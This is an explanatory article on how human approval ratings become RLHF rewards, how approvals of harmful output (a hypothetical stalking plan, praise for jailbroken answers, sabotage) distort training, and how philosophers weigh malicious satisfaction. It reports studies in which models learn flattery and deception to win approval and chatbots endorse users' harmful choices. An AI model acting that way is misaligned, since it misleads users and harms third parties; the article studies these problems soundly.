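# Weighting human approval ratings that reward harmful output in AI training

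## How do approval ratings become a training reward?

AI developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. They collect people's reactions to the chatbot's responses, convert them into a number called the reward, and adjust the language model to write highly rewarded responses more often. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An approval rating is any human signal that somebody liked a response, such as a choice between two responses, a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score or an emoji. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

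Raters sometimes approve of responses that hurt them or somebody else. A harmful approval is an approval rating for a response that is harmful by an independent standard. A developer who finds one can count it like any other rating or change its weight. The effect of changing the weight depends on how the training process uses ratings to update the model.

### Paid raters and users

Ratings come mainly from paid raters, who score responses to other people's requests using written guidelines, and from users, who score responses to their own requests using only their own judgment.

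OpenAI's early instruction-following model, InstructGPT, relied on paid raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used a screening test to select 40 contractors, who ranked the model's responses to prompts, many of them from customers. The paper notes that the procedure therefore fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

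The work has since grown a good deal. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses. *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, Punto Informatico's Italian summary of the investigation, adds that the contractor compares four responses, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the intended behaviour, and scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, and Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that people review some saved chats, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

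A score on this scale mainly measures helpfulness and manner. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that the guidelines call for less flattery and forbid the chatbot to claim personal experiences, and that contractors don't rate factual accuracy except for obvious mistakes. The instructions that Cox saw tell contractors to escalate conversations "with potential safety concerns". International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that, according to one contractor, the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. Two 5s from different months may therefore not mean the same thing.

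Employers check paid raters as well. Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), found that some of the more than ten thousand contractors on OpenAI projects review the others' work, and that some contractors lost their jobs for letting AI write their evaluations. But the checks have limits, and another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose. The contractor doubted that it mattered much because hundreds of other people were rating too.

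Nobody screens the users who give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and no reviewer checks their ratings. But users know what their request was for, while a contractor has to guess. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company has trained on these ratings from ChatGPT users and says they are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

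### From ratings to a reward model

Training involves far more responses than people could rate, so developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to the ratings they have. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that predicts how well people would rate the response. Developers then use it to score responses that no person has seen.

For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

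$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every score doesn't change any prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, print the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in a form that treats all comparisons alike. Putting a weight $w_i$ on each comparison takes one extra symbol:

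$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_i^{-}$ is the one the rater rejected. The logarithm makes the loss large when the reward model gave the rater's choice a low probability. A weight of 1 leaves a comparison unchanged, a weight of one half makes it count as half a comparison, and a weight of 0 removes it. The same formula can be used with scores from 1 to 7 by converting them to pairs. Four scored responses to one prompt make six pairs, and in each pair the response with the higher score is treated as the preferred one.

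Each comparison raises the score of the rater's choice relative to the other response with a force of $w(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to that choice. Suppose $w = 1$ and response $A$ leads by two points. A rater who prefers $A$ adds a force of 0.12, because the model already gave that choice a probability of 0.88. A rater who prefers $B$ adds a force of 0.88 in the other direction, about seven times as much. A single approval that disagrees with most ratings therefore has more force than one that agrees with them.

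The pulls balance when the prediction matches the data. If 70 of 100 raters prefer $A$, 70 pulls of 0.3 offset 30 pulls of 0.7, and the gap settles at about 0.85 points. With weights, the total weight on each side replaces the number of raters. This partly supports the contractor who doubted that sabotage mattered, since one rater in a hundred switching sides moves the gap only from 0.85 to 0.80. But few pairs get a hundred ratings. The reward model pools ratings of similar responses, and where a topic has only a handful, one careless or hostile rater can determine the score.

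### From the reward model to the policy

In the next stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

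A policy that chases the score alone can drift into odd or ungrammatical text, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the objective as

$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has an exact form. It takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

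Because of that exponential, the trained policy can favour a response much more strongly than the raters did. Suppose the raters again favour $A$ by 70 to 30, and the starting model writes $A$ and $B$ equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy also favours $A$ by 7 to 3. With $\beta = 0.5$ it favours $A$ by more than 5 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 4,800 to 1. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but a weak penalty still pushes a modest lead in the ratings towards near-certainty in the behaviour. Changing the weights therefore matters most where approval and disapproval are close to even, because a small shift there can decide which of two responses the policy comes to prefer.

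### Thumbs without pairs

A thumbs-up applies to a single response, with no second response to compare it against. The simplest way to learn from such ratings is to train a classifier, a reward model that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up for each response. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual rating, and each rating can be weighted in the same way. Unlike a comparison, in which the same person judges two responses to the same prompt, a single rating doesn't cancel out the effect of a generous rater or a cheerful topic. The classifier may therefore end up scoring the kind of request, or the kind of person who makes it, along with the answer.

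Another route does without the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts comparisons straight into the training of the policy. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, does something similar with single labels, "desirable" or "undesirable". Its implied reward for a response is

$$r = \log\frac{\text{policy's probability of the response}}{\text{starting model's probability of it}},$$

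which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less. KTO compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, the average of the same quantity over the responses that the policy itself would write. Each label then has a value:

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

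*MR-Align* (2025), a paper that applies KTO to factual accuracy, gives the loss as the average of $\lambda - v$. Training lowers this loss by making approved responses more likely than the reference point and disapproved ones less likely.

The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments with money gambles found that the median person felt a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, which come from that finding, are the weights for all approvals and all disapprovals, respectively. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that finer schemes are possible, and the formula allows a separate $\lambda$ for every rating.

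KTO also differs from Bradley–Terry in how it treats surprising labels. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at the reference point, so labels have the most effect there. Four units away in either direction, a label has about a fourteenth of that effect. If training has already moved the policy far from a response, a stray thumbs-up for it therefore does little under KTO, whereas it would have the most effect under Bradley–Terry.

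In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. They created many of the labels by splitting each comparison into a "desirable" winner and an "undesirable" loser, but they report that KTO's success does not depend on obtaining labels this way. Still, these labels are cleaner than ratings from users, who may click out of annoyance, amusement or malice.

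### Three places for a weight

A developer can weight a single rating while fitting the reward model, using the $w_i$ in the loss above. Because the reward model scores similar responses in a similar way, the weight also affects the scores of responses like the rated one. For the same reason, other people's ratings of similar responses still affect the rated response's score, even when the weight is 0.

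A weight can also act on a whole signal. Developers rarely train on one reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and holds that the relative weighting of such signals shapes the result. In the simplest case the total is a weighted sum,

$$R = a_1 r_{\text{users}} + a_2 r_{\text{safety}} + a_3 r_{\text{correct}} + \dots$$

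and lowering $a_1$ makes user approval count for less everywhere. It is a blunt instrument, since it weakens the thumbs-up for a good explanation of a tax form exactly as much as the thumbs-up for a threat. Too high an $a_1$ has its own cost, and OpenAI suspects a new thumbs signal of having helped to make the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 so flattering.

The last place is the update of the policy. Each response that the policy writes in training moves it by an amount proportional to

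$$u \times (R - b),$$

where $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward that the policy usually earns on that prompt, and $u$ is a weight on the response. A response above the baseline becomes more likely and one below it less likely, and with $u = 0$ the response has no effect. A weight here can single out one harmful response and leave the rest alone. But it applies to text that the policy has only just written, so the developer needs some automatic way to recognise harm on the spot. In DPO and KTO, which train directly on rated responses, a weight on the rating is already a weight on the policy's update.

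Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his former girlfriend has moved away to avoid him, and that he wants to find her new address and turn up at her door to frighten her. The policy writes a workable plan, and he presses thumbs-up. A Project Lily contractor who saw the conversation would have instructions to escalate it. His rating is recorded as a 1, just like another user's thumbs-up for help with a spreadsheet. The rating is honest, since the answer did what he asked. At full weight, it raises the reward model's score for plans of this kind, and the policy becomes a little more likely to write them in response to similar requests.

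## Why do people approve of harmful output, and how often?

The man who wanted his former girlfriend's address pressed thumbs-up because the chatbot gave him what he had asked for. Other people approve of harmful output because they want the chatbot to endorse their bad decision, can't see what is wrong with the answer, want to spoil the training, or honestly think the answer is fine. These approvals all look the same in the training data, but a developer can learn something different from each kind, and a remedy that suits one may be wrong for another.

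### Five reasons for a harmful approval

A rater who wants to harm someone else is often a competent judge of the answer. The stalker knew what he needed, read the plan and decided that it would work. A fraudster who gives a thumbs-up to a convincing phishing email makes the same kind of judgment. The developer learns from these ratings that the response served the rater's purpose. That is no reason to think it less harmful, since a plan that satisfies a stalker is probably one he can use. The ratings also don't reflect what the woman he was stalking would think, because she never saw the conversation.

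Other raters want the chatbot to endorse a harmful choice of their own. In a case The Decoder retold in 2026, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention and called the lack of bins unfortunate. The top-voted human reply on Reddit said visitors should take their rubbish home. The stakes are higher when someone wants to be told it is safe to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A thumbs-up for a yes is poor evidence that the advice was good, because people usually rate advice before they have lived with the results.

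A rater may also be deceived or unable to see the fault. Suppose a chatbot invents a safe dose for a drug and a worried parent thanks it for the clear answer. The parent would withdraw the approval on learning the truth, so the developer learns only that the answer looked good. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with hallucinated (invented) answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but the hallucinations still scored higher. A policy can learn to exploit such ratings by winning approval in ways that don't serve the person, such as flattery or deception, which is called feedback gaming. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes training runs with simulated users in which models reliably learned to do this,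 even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to it.

Sabotage is different because the rating doesn't express the rater's opinion of the answer. Members of an online forum might, for example, agree to give a thumbs-up to every response that recommends mixing bleach with other cleaning products. If the developer knew who they were, their approval would count as evidence against a response, but a single click from a saboteur looks like anybody else's. The public evidence of sabotage is largely confessions, like that of the contractor who sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, and experiments with simulated trolls.

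Finally, the rater may sincerely disagree that the output is harmful. Suppose a crime novelist asks for a scene in which a poisoner explains her method, and likes the result, but a safety classifier marks it as dangerous. The novelist's approval is some evidence that the classifier is wrong. A developer who treats every such approval as a mistake has one less way to discover over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Careful judges also disagree. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked two trained assistants to check 388 statements describing actions that might be harmful to endorse. One assistant judged 85% of them harmful to endorse and the other 97%, so the first found five times as many exceptions.

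People often approve of harmful output for more than one of these reasons at once. Participants in the same study called a flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair", so they wanted its endorsement and also mistook its flattery for impartial judgment.

### Praise inside conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for approval in two public collections of real conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test and compare models. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for their conversation logs. The researchers treated the user's next message, rather than a button click, as a possible rating. "Great job!" counted as positive, while rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for missing information counted as negative.

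They first labelled by hand every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. Feedback was common. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages and 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards contained some. But positive feedback was rare, and much of the feedback in later messages was negative. People who get what they want mostly move on to the next request or leave.

To find out what people praise, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label a larger sample. From each collection they drew 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to a complaint and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper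 request.

Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Liu and colleagues reproduce one conversation in which the user praises the model for a jailbroken answer. Such praise can both express the approval of a user who wanted the content and encourage the model to continue. A developer who used it as positive feedback would train the model to repeat the jailbroken behaviour. The conversation shows that such approvals occur in real logs, but one example is not enough to estimate how often.

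The toxicity comparison doesn't settle that either, because GPT-4o-mini was bad at recognising praise. In the fully labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as positive were actually positive, and it found about a third of all the positive messages. Random mistakes would have made any real difference look smaller, but the mistakes may not have been random.

The two collections also differ in the quality of the prompts that led to praise. In LMSYS, these prompts averaged 0.18 on a separate quality score, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat, they averaged 0.33, slightly above the 0.31 for random prompts. One explanation is that people with real tasks praise good answers to demanding requests, while people testing a model enjoy breaking it. Approval of harmful output may therefore be much rarer on an ordinary chatbot than on a test site.

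Liu and colleagues also used KTO, the method that learns from single labels, to train two small models on the praise and complaints. With the LMSYS feedback, Vicuna-7B stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a short test of general ability, and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on the harder WildBench. Mistral-7B rose from 3.09 to 3.88 on MT-Bench and barely changed on WildBench. Praise for harmful output may have contributed to these poor results, but so may mislabelled messages, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

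### Votes against refusals

Users also vote on Chatbot Arena, a site introduced in the paper *Chatbot Arena*. A user asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 49,938 single-question comparisons from the site to measure how people react to refusals. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right on 88% of held-out examples. The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite limits such as having no access to current prices.

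The last column of the table below gives the score gap that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to the wins and losses, excluding ties. A negative number means the response scores below its average opponent.

| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | +0.1 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | −1.1 |
| Ethical refusal, all prompts | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | −1.9 |
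| Ethical refusal, flagged prompt | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | −1.4 |
| Ethical refusal, unflagged prompt | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | −2.1 |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. Refusals did better when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as sensitive, but they still lost about four times as often as they won. A reward model trained on these votes at full weight would learn to score refusals low, including many that the developer wants.

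Not all of these votes were for harmful output. Seventy per cent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool hadn't flagged, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game, and many of the people who voted against those refusals were probably right. On flagged prompts, refusals lost about 340 comparisons, or 0.7% of the whole dataset. That figure isn't an estimate of how often people approve of harmful output either, because it leaves out comparisons in which both models gave a harmful answer and includes votes for harmless answers, such as a more tactful refusal.

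Tact seems to matter a good deal. Pasch found that among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 480 people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Someone who votes against a refusal may therefore be objecting to its wording and would have accepted a politer one.

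Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch made no causal adjustment. People who send risky prompts may behave differently whatever the chatbot does, so a difference found in a simple comparison may not be caused by the refusal. Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in how chatbots choose their words. Because of it, the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users then sent another message, using the LMSYS and WildChat logs. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal and six showed no clear effect. For the model Koala-13b, a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment.

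The objection is weaker for votes than for continued conversation, because in a vote the same person compares two answers to the same prompt. The 4% win rate against ordinary answers comes from such pairs. Kireyev's results are more useful as a warning about indirect signals. A developer who counts continued use as approval of the answer may instead be measuring the habits of people who send risky prompts.

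### Ratings of flattering advice

The best evidence on people who want their own choices endorsed comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the flattery study. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

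Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher (roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 7). The same replies made them 25 to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. If making amends was the right thing to do, as the Reddit verdicts suggest for the imagined disputes, then participants under controlled conditions gave higher ratings to replies that led them to treat other people worse.

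However, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with plain disapproval and included no neutral reply. A tactful reply that still disagreed might have earned higher ratings. They also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. Still, half a point may matter, since training can turn a modest lead in the ratings into a strong preference in the policy.

Flattering answers are also common. When the researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, including one about copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Far more people ask for personal advice than for help with stalking. If users of commercial chatbots rate answers as these participants did, flattery probably leads to many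 more approvals of harmful output than requests to hurt somebody else do.

### The rater is usually the person who asked

The person who writes the prompt also casts the vote in Chatbot Arena and gives the thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Most ratings on harmful requests therefore come from people who wanted the harmful output.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people would approve of a plan to frighten a former partner, and only those 10 ask for one. If each gets a plan and rates it, the developer sees ten approvals out of ten for something 99% of people would reject. Collecting more ratings from users doesn't correct this selection effect, because the extra ratings on such requests come from the same kind of people.

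Users also decide what to ask based on what they expect a chatbot to answer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* uses votes from the same site to model how people choose whether to send a risky prompt and which chatbot answers best, given that some will refuse. If a strict chatbot drives away people with harmful requests, its developer will see fewer approvals of harmful output even if training has not improved the chatbot.

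People who stay after a refusal may keep trying. In risky WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, Kireyev found that 78% of users' non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Of all follow-ups to a refusal, 41% were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just refused. A user who gets four refusals and then an answer may rate only the answer, leaving the developer with one approval for complying and no ratings for the refusals.

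Paid raters avoid most of this effect because they didn't make the request. When they approve harmful output, the cause is more likely to be haste, missed errors, sabotage or honest disagreement. But they see only the conversations the developer gives them.

### What nobody has measured

None of this work gives the share of approvals on a commercial chatbot that go to harmful output. That share depends on three quantities. If $h$ is the fraction of rated or ratable responses that are harmful, $a_h$ the chance that a harmful response gets an approval, and $a_o$ the chance for any other response, then

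$$\text{harmful share of approvals} = \frac{h\,a_h}{h\,a_h + (1-h)\,a_o}.$$

Suppose that 0.5% of responses are harmful, and that users approve of 10% of those and 5% of the rest. About 1% of approvals then go to harmful output. These numbers are invented, and we can't yet replace them with real ones from public research. Cheng and colleagues measured how much flattery raises a quality score, but not how often users click to approve of it. The value of $h$ depends on the standard of harm, and is much larger if bad personal advice counts than if only dangerous instructions do. The conversation logs are also old. More than half of the LMSYS conversations used Vicuna-13B, and the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues examined used GPT models from 2023. Newer chatbots may refuse and flatter at quite different rates.

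A developer needs to know the share of approvals that went to harmful output for each kind of request, because even a reliable overall figure could mislead. If 1% of all approvals were of harmful output, the other 99% would mostly outweigh them if they were spread evenly over all subjects, but the selection effect concentrates them. A developer with a million approvals might have only 200 on requests for help with stalking, nearly all from people who wanted to stalk somebody, and the reward model would learn its scores for such responses mainly from those 200.

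Nobody has measured what share of harmful approvals each of the five reasons accounts for. Disapproval raises the same problem. WildReward, which trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages, found that users complained about correct refusals. A developer could start by drawing a random sample of approved responses from each subject, having people outside the conversation judge the harm, and asking some of the original raters why they approved. Saboteurs would have reason to lie, but people who had missed an error or disagreed with the safety rules would often say so.

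## Should a person's satisfaction with a harmful output count at all?

A developer can have two reasons to give weight to a rating. The first is that ratings are evidence about the response. If most users like an explanation of a tax form, it is probably clear. A rating used as evidence should count in proportion to its reliability, and estimating that is mostly a matter of statistics. The second is that the developer may want users to be satisfied. In that case, a user's satisfaction with an answer is itself a reason to train the chatbot to give similar answers, and how much it should count is a moral question.

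A developer might count approval ratings as evidence about a response or because the rater's satisfaction matters in itself. If the developer already knew everything about the response, including whom it would help and hurt, the ratings would add no evidence. A developer who cared about satisfaction itself would still count them.

The man who wanted to frighten his former girlfriend gave a reliable rating. The moral question is whether his pleasure in the plan is any reason to provide it, even a weak one that her fear easily outweighs.

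AI researchers who want to build machines around human preferences need an answer to this question. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that would have no goals of their own and would try to satisfy people's preferences while staying uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine needs a rule for dealing with people who prefer that someone else suffer.

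### The case for ignoring malicious satisfaction

The best-known argument for giving this kind of satisfaction no weight comes from a utilitarian, someone who judges actions or rules by how much good they do in total. In the essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi measures that good by how far people get what they prefer. He then leaves some preferences out. His argument has four steps:

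1. What is good for a person depends ultimately on that person's own preferences.
2. People have a moral reason to satisfy one another's preferences because of general goodwill and human sympathy.
3. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of malice.
4. Malicious preferences therefore don't belong in the total.

Harsanyi would leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if the person had all the facts, had thought carefully and still wanted the same thing.

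The third step is hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't quite follow from it. Perhaps the only reason nobody has to help the stalker is that the woman's fear matters more than his pleasure. To give his pleasure zero weight, Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that goodwill gives us no reason to want someone to enjoy another person's suffering. Many people would accept that claim, but he asserts it more than he argues for it.

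The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers another reason in *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986), which distinguishes filters on outputs from filters on inputs. An output filter forbids certain decisions, whatever people prefer. Most legal rights work like this. An input filter refuses to count certain preferences. Goodin argues that counting a degrading preference disrespects its target, even if the decision goes in her favour. Suppose the woman learned that a company had counted her stalker's enjoyment of her fear in favour of the plan, then refused because the total was negative. She could reasonably feel insulted even though the company made the right decision.

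Goodin also notes that after an output filter has removed some options, perverse preferences can still affect the choice among the rest. This could easily happen in training if a developer blocks complete stalking plans but keeps learning from stalkers' ratings of everything else. The hints and partial answers that help stalkers most would then earn the most approval.

Goodin would prefer to justify the filter by people's wider preferences. People might agree to give up their wishes to interfere with others if everyone else did the same. The stalker presumably doesn't want his enemies' pleasure in hurting him to count. But this argument gives a secure majority little reason to protect a minority, and Goodin concedes that people who will never need the protection must accept the rule on moral grounds.

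The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, which are about what a person gets for himself, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. Counting my neighbours' dislike of me would give my interests less weight than theirs, and counting friends' good wishes would give a popular person's interests extra weight. Dworkin's category is wider than Harsanyi's, which covers only hostile preferences. The economist Ng, replying to Harsanyi, would also ignore both kindly and malicious concern for other people's welfare, but only where it makes no difference to the happiness of the person who feels it, so the stalker's actual enjoyment would still count.

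Russell drew on Harsanyi in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a simplified form, he writes one person's overall satisfaction as

$$U_{\text{Alice}} = w_{\text{Alice}} + c\,w_{\text{Bob}},$$

where $w$ is how well each person's own life is going and $c$ is how much Alice cares about Bob. If $c$ is positive, she is glad when he does well. If it is negative, she is glad when he does badly. With $c = -0.5$, a loss of 10 for Bob gives Alice a gain of 5. Russell's suggestion, following Harsanyi, is that a machine could ignore the negative term. It would then count Bob's loss of 10 and nothing for Alice's pleasure in it.

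Envy makes this harder. If Alice loses $e$ points of satisfaction for every point by which Bob is ahead of her, then

$$U_{\text{Alice}} = w_{\text{Alice}} - e\,(w_{\text{Bob}} - w_{\text{Alice}}) = (1+e)\,w_{\text{Alice}} - e\,w_{\text{Bob}}.$$

Bob's wellbeing again counts negatively, as it does with malice. Much ordinary ambition looks like this, including a job applicant's pleasure in having a better cover letter than everyone else. Few people would want a chatbot to ignore that pleasure. Harsanyi admitted he knew of no clear formal test for which interests are legitimate, and thought a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward.

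### The case for counting every satisfaction

Classical utilitarians would count the stalker's pleasure and rely on the harm to outweigh it. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham argues that even the vilest criminal's pleasure in his crime would not deserve condemnation if it stood alone. He holds that it never does stand alone, because so much pain follows that the pleasure is "as nothing" in comparison. In a footnote on motives such as malice and cruelty, he adds that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good".

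The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the same view with a thought experiment in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He imagined a universe with only one conscious being, who wrongly believes that others exist and are in agony, and delights in the thought. Smart preferred this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same delusion, because the deluded sadist is happy and can't hurt anyone. He thought that people recoil from the sadist because sadists in our own universe do harm. He compared this reaction to the disgust for cheese that someone would develop if he got an electric shock whenever he ate it as a child.

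A chatbot could create a similar case by making up a report that the woman is living in terror, which the man believes and enjoys without doing anything more. Smart would say that the pleasure in itself is good, and Harsanyi would give it no weight. In practice, such reports would probably feed the man's obsession. Smart held that in real cases there are always enough other reasons to abhor sadism.

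*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) takes a position in between. It argues for leaving out racist and malicious satisfactions, but only where this protects somebody whose preferences conflict with them. A reader's enjoyment of the cruelty in a crime novel has no real victim, so the rule would give no reason to withhold the story.

The dispute matters most when one harm pleases many people. Suppose pupils at a school ask a chatbot for a humiliating made-up story about a classmate. They pass it around, and everyone who enjoys her humiliation approves. Each approval is worth 1 and the harm to her costs 20. The totals are:

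| People who approve | Each approval counts 1 | Each approval counts ½ | Approvals don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19 | −19.5 | −20 |
| 20 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 21 | +1 | −9.5 | −20 |
| 41 | +21 | +0.5 | −20 |
| 1,000 | +980 | +480 | −20 |

If every approval counts in full, the story becomes acceptable at the 21st approval. Halving the weight only raises the number needed to 41. If the weight is zero, no number of approvals makes the story acceptable.

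Critics have long raised this objection to utilitarianism. Chang recounts an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable that a small minority lives among them. Adding up everyone's feelings might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that such cases are fanciful, since no actual Nazi's hatred was intense enough to outweigh the suffering of the Jews. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be very intense, because at any intensity, enough persecutors per victim will tip the total. With a chatbot, such a ratio could be realistic, since thousands of people can enjoy one story about one person.

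But the 21st approval makes the total positive only if the harm stays at 20. The classmate's humiliation probably grows as more people read the story, and if each new reader adds more than 1 to the harm, the total gets worse with every approval. With stalking, each new stalker usually has a new victim, so 21 stalkers with 21 victims give a total of 21 − 420 = −399. The classical view therefore condemns most of the harmful outputs a chatbot might produce, though a critic can fairly say that it does so for the wrong reason. Chang quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who objected to giving a person's joy from torturing the same weight as his enjoyment of food or shelter.

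Bentham's view also does not support training on all approvals at full weight. His sum includes the victim's pain, but the classmate never rated the story, so the training data would contain 21 approvals and no record of a harm worth 20. Unless the developer adds the harm from another source, even a single approval gives a positive total.

A utilitarian who rejects Harsanyi's argument about goodwill can still have a good reason to ignore malicious approval. Harsanyi argues that utilitarians should choose general rules and consider what would happen if everyone knew them. A rule that allowed people to break promises whenever this did slightly more good would make promises much less useful, because nobody could rely on them. The weight on a rating is also a general rule, since it affects how the chatbot responds to everyone with a similar request. If people knew that enough approvals would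 make a cruel story acceptable, they would have a reason to collect them. Someone who agrees with Smart that the pleasure is good in itself could therefore still choose a weight of zero.

### Because of the harm, or despite it

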